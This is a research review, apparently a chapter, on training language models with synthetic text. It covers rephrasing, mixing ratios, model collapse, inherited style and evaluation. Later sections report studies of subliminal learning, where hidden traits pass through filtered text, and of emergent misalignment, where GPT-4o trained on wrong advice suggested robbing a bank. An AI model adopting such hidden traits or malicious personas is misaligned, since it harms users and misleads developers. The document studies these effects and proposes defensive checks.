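Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes how the developers had a language model rewrite fact-rich text in different styles and from different perspectives. They did this because a model learns too little from one pass through such text, and repeated passes over the same words bring smaller and smaller gains. The language model rewrote long documents piece by piece, with its earlier output as context, so that the whole stayed coherent. The developers then checked whether each rewritten passage still meant the same as its source.

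They compared three ways of training an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text, using closed-book questions from SimpleQA.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

The amount of training was about the same each time, so the gain came mostly from the rewording. A single rewrite produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points, perhaps because the model had seen the original wording earlier in its training. The developers rewrote each large collection at most twice, and they list factual accuracy and invented statements as unsolved problems. The SimpleQA scores show that the model recalled more facts, but they don't measure how many facts the rewrites changed.

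In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had earlier expanded a small collection of 265 articles and short books much further, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and concepts in each text, then wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts.

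| Model | Without the texts | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| After training on the synthetic text | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Training provided about 80% of the benefit of looking up the passages, and doing both worked best. The student also beat its teacher, GPT-4, which scored 51.30% without the texts, so the student's gains didn't come only from what GPT-4 already knew. Training on the original texts made Llama worse than before. Plain paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose so slowly that Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens.

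They also had GPT-4 count the false claims in summaries that the models wrote from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts made many more false claims and added few important true ones. The model trained on synthetic text added important true claims with only a small increase in false ones. This is some of the best evidence that synthetic text can make a model more truthful about its sources, though it relies on GPT-4's counts.

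Nothing in the synthetic text was supposed to be new, so Yang and colleagues offer a simple model of why it helps. A source may link A to B in one place and B to C in another, and a student that memorises both may still not link A to C. Each synthetic document has a chance of spelling out a missing link:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here t is the number of synthetic documents, p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C is the further share that follows from them. Some types of missing link are easier to supply than others. The chance that one more document supplies a link of type k is a_k, and μ(k) is the proportion of missing links of that type. Accuracy rises quickly, then slowly, and levels off at p + C.

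In the model, every deduction is valid, but Singha Roy and colleagues found that combining two supported scientific findings can produce an untested conclusion. Yang and colleagues fact-checked some of the synthetic text generated from a few books by hand and found no errors, but they warn that the teacher might produce more made-up claims when the source is a complex research paper.

Their method also repeats a source's content enough that errors in the source matter. It produced about 1.7 million tokens per text, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues usually needed to plant a false claim. Those tokens cover everything in the text, so a minor error would get only a small part of them, while a paper's central claim would get far more. A developer who expands papers this much should check the central claims first.

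### The best share of synthetic text

The largest study of mixing ratios suggests using about 30% synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text, then measured the models' loss on ordinary text they had not seen. Models trained on one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original pages alone, at least with large amounts of data. Models trained only on reworded pages did not have this advantage.

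The best share of synthetic text depended on the kind of text. For pages reworded in clear, encyclopedia-like English, it was about 30% throughout. For question-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbook chapters that the teacher wrote from scratch, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The 30% is an estimate, because the finer search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

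*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports a much higher figure. The researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Format of the synthetic text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

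The web text in these mixtures scored only 11.82 on its own, so every mixture scored higher than either the web text or the synthetic text alone. When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture also scored higher than their best collection of plain web text, and scores peaked at 60–80% synthetic text.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. One measured loss on ordinary text, which tends to be lower when the training text is similar. The other used benchmarks full of questions, where training on questions and answers tends to raise scores. The benchmark researchers warn against mistaking data that matches a test's format for better data. Their synthetic text also lowered scores on some tests of common sense. A developer working from papers should therefore try several ratios on a small model and score them on the intended task.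 Neither study counted false statements, so neither ratio is known to be best for accuracy.

The same caution applies to the choice of teacher. Kang and colleagues found that a teacher of 70 billion parameters was no better than one of 8 billion, and the benchmark study found little benefit beyond 1 billion. In that study, variety mattered more than tidiness. Only 68% of the mathematics texts by the small model SmolLM2 had complete solutions, compared with all of those by Qwen 3, yet student models learned more from SmolLM2's texts. Of 1,000 texts by Qwen 3, 115 began with the same words. But these teachers were rewording web pages. A very small teacher could do much worse with a report of a clinical trial, and benchmark averages would hardly change if it altered a dose or left out an exception.

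The order of the training data may matter too. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a small language model trained on a constant mixture of real text and text from a weak teacher predicted new text worse than one trained on real text alone. Training on good synthetic text first and real text afterwards improved the result. The experiment was small, but developers can easily train on the original papers last. Dang and colleagues similarly put known facts at the end of training to limit forgetting.

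Fine-tuning adds the question of cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares what a fixed budget of $13,000 buys when a human-written example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. Mixtures did no better than either source alone, possibly because each diluted the other. In the mixtures, 95–99% of the budget went to human examples, but 57–87% of the examples were still synthetic because of the price difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mixtures that are mostly human.

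Training on synthetic examples can lead to fewer errors than training on human-written ones. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. Models trained on synthetic answers made up less information than models trained on answers from crowd workers. Training a model on its own answers worked about as well as training it on those of a stronger model, GPT-4o. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model copying another's style practises on sentences it would not write itself, so it is less prepared to continue from its own. The result comes from one manual, and the models could read the relevant passages. Still, it shows that a round of training on a model's own output can reduce errors.

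### How rare content disappears

Many rounds can have the opposite effect. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) retrained models on text that earlier models had generated. The later models had permanent defects and lost the rare parts of the original data. The paper calls this model collapse and reports it in language models and two other kinds of generative model.

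Chance alone can cause it. Suppose that 200 papers each report one finding, and that a particular rare finding is in just one of them. A model learns how common each finding is and writes 200 new reports by drawing findings at random in those proportions. The next model sees only the new reports. If a finding appears in k of M reports, the chance that it is missing from the next M is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)^M$$

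With k = 1 and M = 200, that is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the finding is missing, no later model can bring it back. The table gives the chance that the finding has disappeared after several rounds, both for this collection and for one ten times as large in which ten papers report it.

| Rounds | 1 of 200 reports | 10 of 2,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
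| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The average number of reports with the finding stays at one, because the cases where it spreads balance those where it vanishes. It survives ten rounds in 16% of cases, so in those cases it appears in about six reports on average, which makes it look six times as common as it was.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) prove in *Lost in Retraining* that if a model simply matches the frequencies in its data, this process eventually fills the whole sample with one item, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The rare finding would therefore have a 1 in 200 chance. Reaching a single item would typically take hundreds of rounds, but the table shows that rare items start to disappear immediately.

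Real models can lose rare content faster than by chance alone, because developers often generate text at a low temperature, which favours probable words. Suppose a teacher model assigns a probability of 1 in 200 to the rare finding and the rest to a common one. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the rare finding drops to about 1 in 1,900 in a single round. However, Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature made over-broad summaries less likely, so developers face a trade-off. The effect is smaller when the teacher is given the paper as input, because the finding is then in the text and more probable.

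### Keeping the original data

In the example, each new set of reports replaces the last one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the real data and adding each round's synthetic data to it. When the data accumulated, the collapse did not occur.

In the example, if the 200 original papers stay in the collection and every round adds 200 reports drawn from everything so far, at least one copy of the rare finding always remains. There is about a 5% chance that ten rounds add no further copies, leaving it in 1 of 2,200 documents. That makes the finding hard for a model to learn, but a developer who notices the gap can still write more text about it.

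According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on a large accumulated stock of synthetic data still does worse than one trained on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that when every round mixes real and synthetic data, the synthetic share is safe only up to a limit that depends on the task.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even though the original data is still present. Nobody has shown which case applies to large language models.

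Jangjoo and colleagues found that very little real data can be enough. In several simple statistical models, adding one real data point in every round prevented collapse, however much synthetic data there was. But preventing collapse is a weaker achievement than staying accurate. In one of their examples, the model has to estimate the average of a count, such as the number of side effects per patient. With m real data points per round and a true average of θ, their result implies that the estimate keeps varying, with a typical relative error of

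$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m\theta}}$$

If the true average is 4, the typical error is about 35% with one real data point per round and 3.5% with 100. One randomly chosen real paper per round would bring back the lost finding only about once in 200 rounds. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions from their models. Storing papers costs little, so a developer has little reason to use only the minimum amount of real data.

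Another remedy changes the loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, in *ForTIFAI* (2025), noticed that models are more confident about text they generated themselves than about new text. Their loss ignores every token that the model already gives a probability above a threshold γ:

$$L = -\sum_{t:\; p_t \le \gamma} \log p_t$$

Here p_t is the probability of the token at position t. Training then concentrates on the less predictable tokens, where rare content is more likely to appear. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), the method lets a model train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses.

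This could backfire when the synthetic text contains errors, because mistakes are often improbable tokens too. A developer who uses this loss should therefore check the text more strictly. Checking can prevent collapse, but *Temperature, Not Knowledge* also cites evidence that biased data selection can speed it up. The WildSci vote introduced such a bias by favouring easy questions.

### One round of training on papers

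Most developers who make training text from papers face much less risk than these experiments suggest, because the teacher model works from the papers themselves, the developer still has them afterwards, and there may be only one round. The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who tested a single round at a fairly large scale. Reworded text did no visible damage, but textbook chapters written from scratch raised the loss in ways that resembled the predictions about model collapse.

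That difference gives a rough guide to the risk. Summaries and paraphrases of papers are close to reworded text, since every sentence is based on something in the paper. Reasoning traces and background explanations are closer to the textbook chapters, because the teacher model supplies much of the content. Any collapse-like damage after one round will probably come from these traces and explanations.

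A single round can still lose rare findings through filtering. Gokdemir and colleagues wrote one question per passage and kept about a tenth of the questions. If a finding appeared in only one passage and the filter treated its question like any other, the finding would have about a 90% chance of being lost, which is higher than after ten rounds of the random copying described above. They were building a test, where gaps matter less than in a training set. Developers building a training set can address this by writing several items about each finding or setting a minimum number of items for each paper.

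There may also be more rounds than a developer realises. A student trained on the OSSAS summaries, for example, is already two steps from the original teacher. Researchers have also used language models to help write some recent papers. To train the next student, the developer should generate new text from the papers rather than the old summaries, so that omissions do not build up.

Developers can measure how much rare information the synthetic text loses. Before generating anything, they can list 100 rare findings and exceptions from the papers, such as "no effect in patients over 65", and then count how many appear in the finished training set. If only 60 do, the other 40 were lost before the student started training, and developers can return to those papers and add what is missing.

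## Style, confidence and hidden traits passed on by training

A student model learns its teacher's style as well as the content, and it usually learns the style first. When the prose is confident and well organised, people checking it can miss false statements. Training can also pass on traits that nobody could find by reading the text.

Models learn style before facts partly because style repeats. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 training answers end with a paragraph that starts with "Overall". One pass through the data raises the probability of "Overall" at that point 8,000 times, but may reinforce one trial's exception for patients over 65 only once. The base model can also usually write in the style already and only has to learn to do so more often, whereas it has to learn a new fact from scratch. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the model likewise learned the format of the task before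 most of the new facts.

### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In an early demonstration, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The table shows how closely the answers of one model, LLaMA, came to resemble ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same question, which shows about how close an imitator could get.

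| Measure | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Models trained on ChatGPT's answers had fully picked up its tone after the first 20 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the model explained a machine-learning method using ChatGPT's structure of an opening overview, a list and a closing summary, but got the content completely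 wrong.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27. Copying a teacher's manner also made the students' text less toxic.

Later work shows that imitation can pass on more than style. The OpenThoughts model more than doubled its score on hard science questions without any rewards. It had roughly 70 times as much training text as the largest set in the 2023 study, the text spelled out the reasoning, and the base model was better. This fits the prediction by Gudibande and colleagues that closing the gap would take far more data or a stronger base model. But the old problem persisted in the medical audit, where the student gave more right answers in smoother prose while a larger share of its steps were false.

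### Imitating real introductions

Human-written text can cause a similar problem. In *LECTOR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 papers from *Nature Communications* to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write a paper's introduction from its other sections and reference list. One version learned by imitating the real introductions, and others learned from rewards. LECTOR, the full method, also uses rewards but first has the model map out the paper's argument. All scores run from 0 to 1.

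| Training | Writing quality | Consistency with the paper | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.546 | 0.453 | 0.444 |
| Imitation, one pass | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.399 |
| Imitation, five passes | 0.393 | 0.423 | 0.373 |
| Rewards, writing directly | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| Rewards, mapping the argument first (LECTOR) | 0.834 | 0.486 | 0.530 |

Nearly all the loss in writing quality came in the first pass, while consistency and citations kept getting worse after that. Xiao and colleagues think the model memorised the wording and structure of particular introductions without learning how to build an argument, but they did not test this explanation separately.

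Another possible explanation is that the judge model gives higher scores to text that reads like a model's. The same judge supplied some of the rewards and some of the scores, which gives the rewarded models an advantage. But eight experts who read introductions to 20 papers also rated LECTOR above the base model, by 3.73 to 2.38 out of 5. They gave the real introductions 3.52, so a model that imitated those well should also have scored above the base model, but the experts did not rate the imitation-trained model.

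Rewards can also shape a model's style. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reward for writing quality and kept the others, the model improved on what the remaining rewards measured, but its writing quality fell to 0.258, far below the base model's.

### Confidence and needless rechecking

A student can also learn a teacher's habit without the skill that makes the habit useful. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, studied this with teachers they had made hard to learn from, as a company might do to stop others from copying its model. They trained each teacher to keep answering correctly while writing less like a smaller model. One such teacher, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as before this training, but its student, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 74.4% to 26.3%.

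After training, the students got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly before. On knowledge questions, they often wrote fluent, confident answers that were false. On reasoning questions, they had learned to recheck their work but not when to stop. They would reach the right answer, write something like "Wait, let me verify", and change to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.

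Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that the overconfidence began in the teacher's reward training, which can encourage guessing. Their student models learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from finished text, and the teachers were sabotaged, so these failures are probably much rarer in ordinary training. However, student models do pick up the language of rechecking from ordinary text, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment with shuffled reasoning steps.

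The sabotaged teachers' own test scores did not reveal the damage, so a developer should train a small student model on a sample of the text before paying for the full set.

### Marks that a reader can see

Some inherited habits are easy to spot, such as using lists where a paragraph would do, adding a summary to every answer, or rechecking simple arithmetic. A student model may also identify itself as another company's model if its training text includes answers in which the teacher gives its own name. A developer can remove most of those answers with a simple search.

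Stock phrases are weaker evidence of where a habit came from. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, GPT-o3 and LECTOR both wrote in their introductions to the same physics paper that a unified framework "has remained elusive". The human introduction has no such phrase. But the researchers did not train LECTOR on GPT-o3's writing. Both models had instructions to point out a gap in earlier research, and the phrase is a common way to do that.

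### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This student model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before the training.

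In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran the closest experiment to rewriting papers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes work. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The table shows how much more often this copy named the animal than one trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love it.

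| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in the student's preference |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and for those two it hardly changed when the sentences insulted the animal. A student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points after training on faithful paraphrases of sentences such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". These paraphrases would pass a support check because they keep the meaning of the originals.

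Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They filtered out anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on the answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a control run with a slightly different set-up, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the instructions alone did not cause the gain.

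A harder skill did not pass through written text. The teacher had learned to predict the four numbers that a small random neural network produces from four others. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's word probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those numbers, while those of a student trained on the teacher's finished text explained none. The second student did learn the format, always answering with four numbers, which the base model almost never did.

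### Why the starting model matters

In the original experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts these numbers on average:

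$$v = \operatorname{average}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\,\big]$$

Here x is a prompt unrelated to the trait, and h is the model's list of activations for that instruction and prompt. The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model talk about cats, but also slightly changes which numbers it writes when continuing a sequence. These side effects are accidents of how that particular model developed.

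If the student and teacher start as copies of the same model, moving along v has the same side effects in both. Training the student on the teacher's numbers favors changes that make those numbers more probable. Moving along v does that, so the student shifts in roughly the same direction and comes to like cats too. In a different model, the direction for cats has different side effects, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't push the student along it.

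The experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Reversing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the preference. When they tested directions from two models on each other's text, the directions mostly helped predict only text from their own model.

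### How far the effect extends

Replications confirm subliminal learning but show that it varies greatly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students named some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favored them. A simple classifier trained to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

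The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained only LoRA's added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. The effect was also tied to the opening instruction the student saw in training. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

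Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect fragile. That is reassuring for developers who train whole models, but many use LoRA and often keep the same opening instruction when they release the model.

The risk is probably low when a large model from one company teaches a small model from another. It is higher when a model trains on its own output, as in STaR. Developers have a good reason to train models this way, because Lewis and colleagues found that it can reduce invented facts. None of these experiments tested whether a habit such as overstating results passes from one model to another through faithful paraphrases of papers. Such a habit could matter more than a preference for dolphins, and researchers could easily test for it with the same design.

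### When wrong advice changes wider conduct

Training a model on wrong answers in one field can also change how it behaves in others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and science, with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misconduct, but training on the correct answers did not. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly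 wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones.

The proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Making such a character more prominent is an efficient way to make bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

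The researchers then mixed right and wrong answers to see how many wrong ones would cause misconduct. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona became more active with only 5% wrong answers, before any misconduct appeared in the tests. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misconduct from the model that had learned insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well.

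*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) gives a second, less useful estimate. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on similar mixtures in four fields. Their graphs show noticeable effects on conduct in health, finance and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none in code. But they describe the effect of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. They also use GPT-4o without fine-tuning as the case with 100% correct data, so they can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning.

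The effect of wrong data depends on which examples the training set contains, as well as on their share. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples from a training set lowered the rate of misconduct by 5 points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

Text made from papers is unlikely to reach 25% wrong answers after filtering. The experts who checked CS-54K rejected about 8% of the pairs. Those faults also differ from the ones in these experiments, where a model was told to give wrong answers throughout. Scattered errors, such as a missing age limit or a wrong number, don't suggest a malicious adviser, so false facts are probably a greater danger than misconduct. Still, 8% is above the level at which the internal warning sign appeared. Wang and colleagues recommend taking the most care over data used near the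 end of training, which is usually when fine-tuning happens.

### Checking for inherited style and traits

Developers can measure stock phrases by comparing the student's writing with human papers:

$$r = \frac{c_{\text{student}}/N_{\text{student}}}{c_{\text{human}}/N_{\text{human}}}$$

Here c is the number of times a phrase occurs and N is the number of words. If "remained elusive" occurs 40 times in 200,000 words of the student's output and 20 times in 2 million words of human papers, the student uses it 20 times as often. The developer should calculate the same ratio for the teacher and the base model. If it is high for the teacher and the student but not for the base model, the student probably learned the phrase in training. Older papers make a better comparison because researchers now use language models to help write papers.

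Counting words such as "may" and "suggest" gives a rough measure of confidence. But a student model could use as many of these words as its base model while hedging settled facts and stating doubtful claims outright. A better test is to collect 200 results that researchers stated cautiously, have both models summarise them, and count how many summaries keep the caution. If the base model keeps it in 160 summaries and the student in 120, training has made the student more assertive.

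Using teacher models from different families should dilute the habits of each one and makes a hidden trait less likely to pass to the student. It helps less with accuracy, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Each teacher should cover every subject, or the student may learn one style for biology and another for physics.

The most informative check is to train a second student on human text about the same papers, using the same settings and amount of text. If only the student trained on synthetic text puts a summary after every answer, the habit probably came from the teacher. The human text is only for comparison, since imitating real introductions made Xiao and colleagues' model worse.

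The best way to check a student model for hidden traits is to compare it with a second student trained on the base model's own answers to the same prompts, as in the letter-counting experiment. The developer then has to ask both students about things the training text never mentions. Gisler and colleagues also suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, which may reveal a problem that reading the text would not.

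## Testing the trained model

Developers should run every test on both the student and its base model, with the same questions and settings, and compare the results, because some of the student's strengths and faults may come from the base model. Six tests cover most of the damage that training on synthetic text can do.

| Test | What it measures | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the training papers | Whether the student learned the findings and their limits | It is right only when a question resembles a training question |
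| Held-out known facts | Forgetting | It misses facts that the base model knew |
| Open-ended writing | How many claims have support, and how broad they are | It makes more unsupported or over-broad claims |
| Citations | Whether the cited works exist and back the claims | It invents more of them |
| Questions it can't answer | Willingness to say "I don't know" | It guesses where the base model declined |
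| A sample of reasoning steps | Step error rate | Steps get worse while final answers improve |

The known facts are identified by sorting facts before training. The last test works like the medical audit described earlier. The first test also requires decontamination, which means removing the test questions from the training data, because a student model may remember a question it saw in training.

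### New questions on the training papers

Even new questions can be too easy if they resemble the training questions. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, and nearly half of those answers included extra details. But the test questions were very similar to the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical.

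To find out whether the model had learned anything new, Porwal and colleagues picked 39 names of functions and settings from the library. Some names suggest what the function does, such as "add_data", and others don't, such as "test_cache". They ran up to four tests on each name, stopping at the first failure.

| Test | Names that suggest the function | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
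| Name the right function for a task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 of 9 | none left |
| Compare it with an equivalent in another product | 0 of 1 | none left |

The paper reports 0% retrieval for uncommon names, but that is 0 of only 3. The first row is better evidence, because the gap between 20 of 23 and 3 of 16 suggests that the model mostly guessed from the names. However, Porwal and colleagues did not run these tests on the base model, which might have guessed just as well. If it had also described 20 of the 23 functions with helpful names, the fine-tuning would have added nothing to that result.

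Developers can use the same kinds of question for papers. For the invented trial, they could name the drug and ask for its effect, or describe the effect and ask for the drug. They could also offer 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 points as options, so that a vague memory of "about 3" isn't enough. Someone who has read the whole paper should write the questions, and at least one should be about an exception, such as the patients over 65. Questions based on the same passages as the training text will leave out the same exceptions.

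### Open-ended writing and citations

Short questions don't show what a model adds when it writes freely. The broadest test of this for science is SciFactCheck. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* to compare science-tuned models with the general models they came from. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt names a concept, and the model writes a 200-word paragraph about it from memory, then lists references to support it.

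For most fields, the concepts came from review articles with more than 100 citations. Those in arts and humanities came from an encyclopedia of philosophy. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested 18 models, including seven pairs of a base model and its science-tuned version, and measured four things:

- Claim support. Software splits the paragraph into single claims and checks each one. A tool called OpenFActScore looks for support in the full text of the review article or encyclopedia entry. A second tool, VeriScore, searches the web, but because of its cost it covered only three of the pairs.
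- Internal confidence. This is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so values closer to 0 mean more confidence.
- Assertive wording. A classifier rates how certain each sentence sounds, from 1 to 6.
- Citations. Software looks up the cited works in Crossref, a registry of publications, and accepts a citation if the title closely matches a real one.

The citation score combines the share of listed citations that are real with the number of real ones. If a model lists n citations and v of them are real, the score is

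$$\text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{5},\,1\right)$$

The 5 is the median number of citations that the models listed. A model that lists only two citations, both real, scores 0.57, which is hardly better than the 0.53 for a model that lists ten, of which four are real.

The table gives the scores before and after scientific training, with claim support as measured by OpenFActScore.

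| Base model → science-tuned model | Claim support | Internal confidence | Assertive wording | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | −0.360 → −0.374 | 4.79 → 4.79 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | −0.116 → −0.173 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | −0.114 → −0.105 | 4.81 → 4.79 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
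| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | −0.097 → −0.141 | 4.85 → 4.91 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | −0.149 → −0.108 | 4.83 → 4.85 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | −0.166 → −0.228 | 4.77 → 4.82 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | −0.205 → −0.169 | 4.79 → 4.80 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the science-tuned models are less reliable on every type of error. The table supports this for citations, where all seven models got worse. Claim support fell clearly in five models and hardly changed in the two SciTulu models. The two checking tools gave conflicting results for OpenScholar, whose VeriScore rating rose from 0.604 to 0.629.

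The paper also concludes that science-tuned models are less confident internally but sound more certain. This holds on average, but not for most pairs of base and tuned models. Internal confidence fell in the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger ones. Only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B became both less confident internally and clearly more assertive. A developer training a 32-billion-parameter model shouldn't expect this pattern.

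The effects are mostly small. In the five pairs where claim support fell, it fell by 0.09 to 0.30 standard deviations. Each of the four largest drops amounts to roughly one more unsupported claim in a paragraph of 20 claims. Citation scores fell by 0.14 to 0.51 standard deviations.

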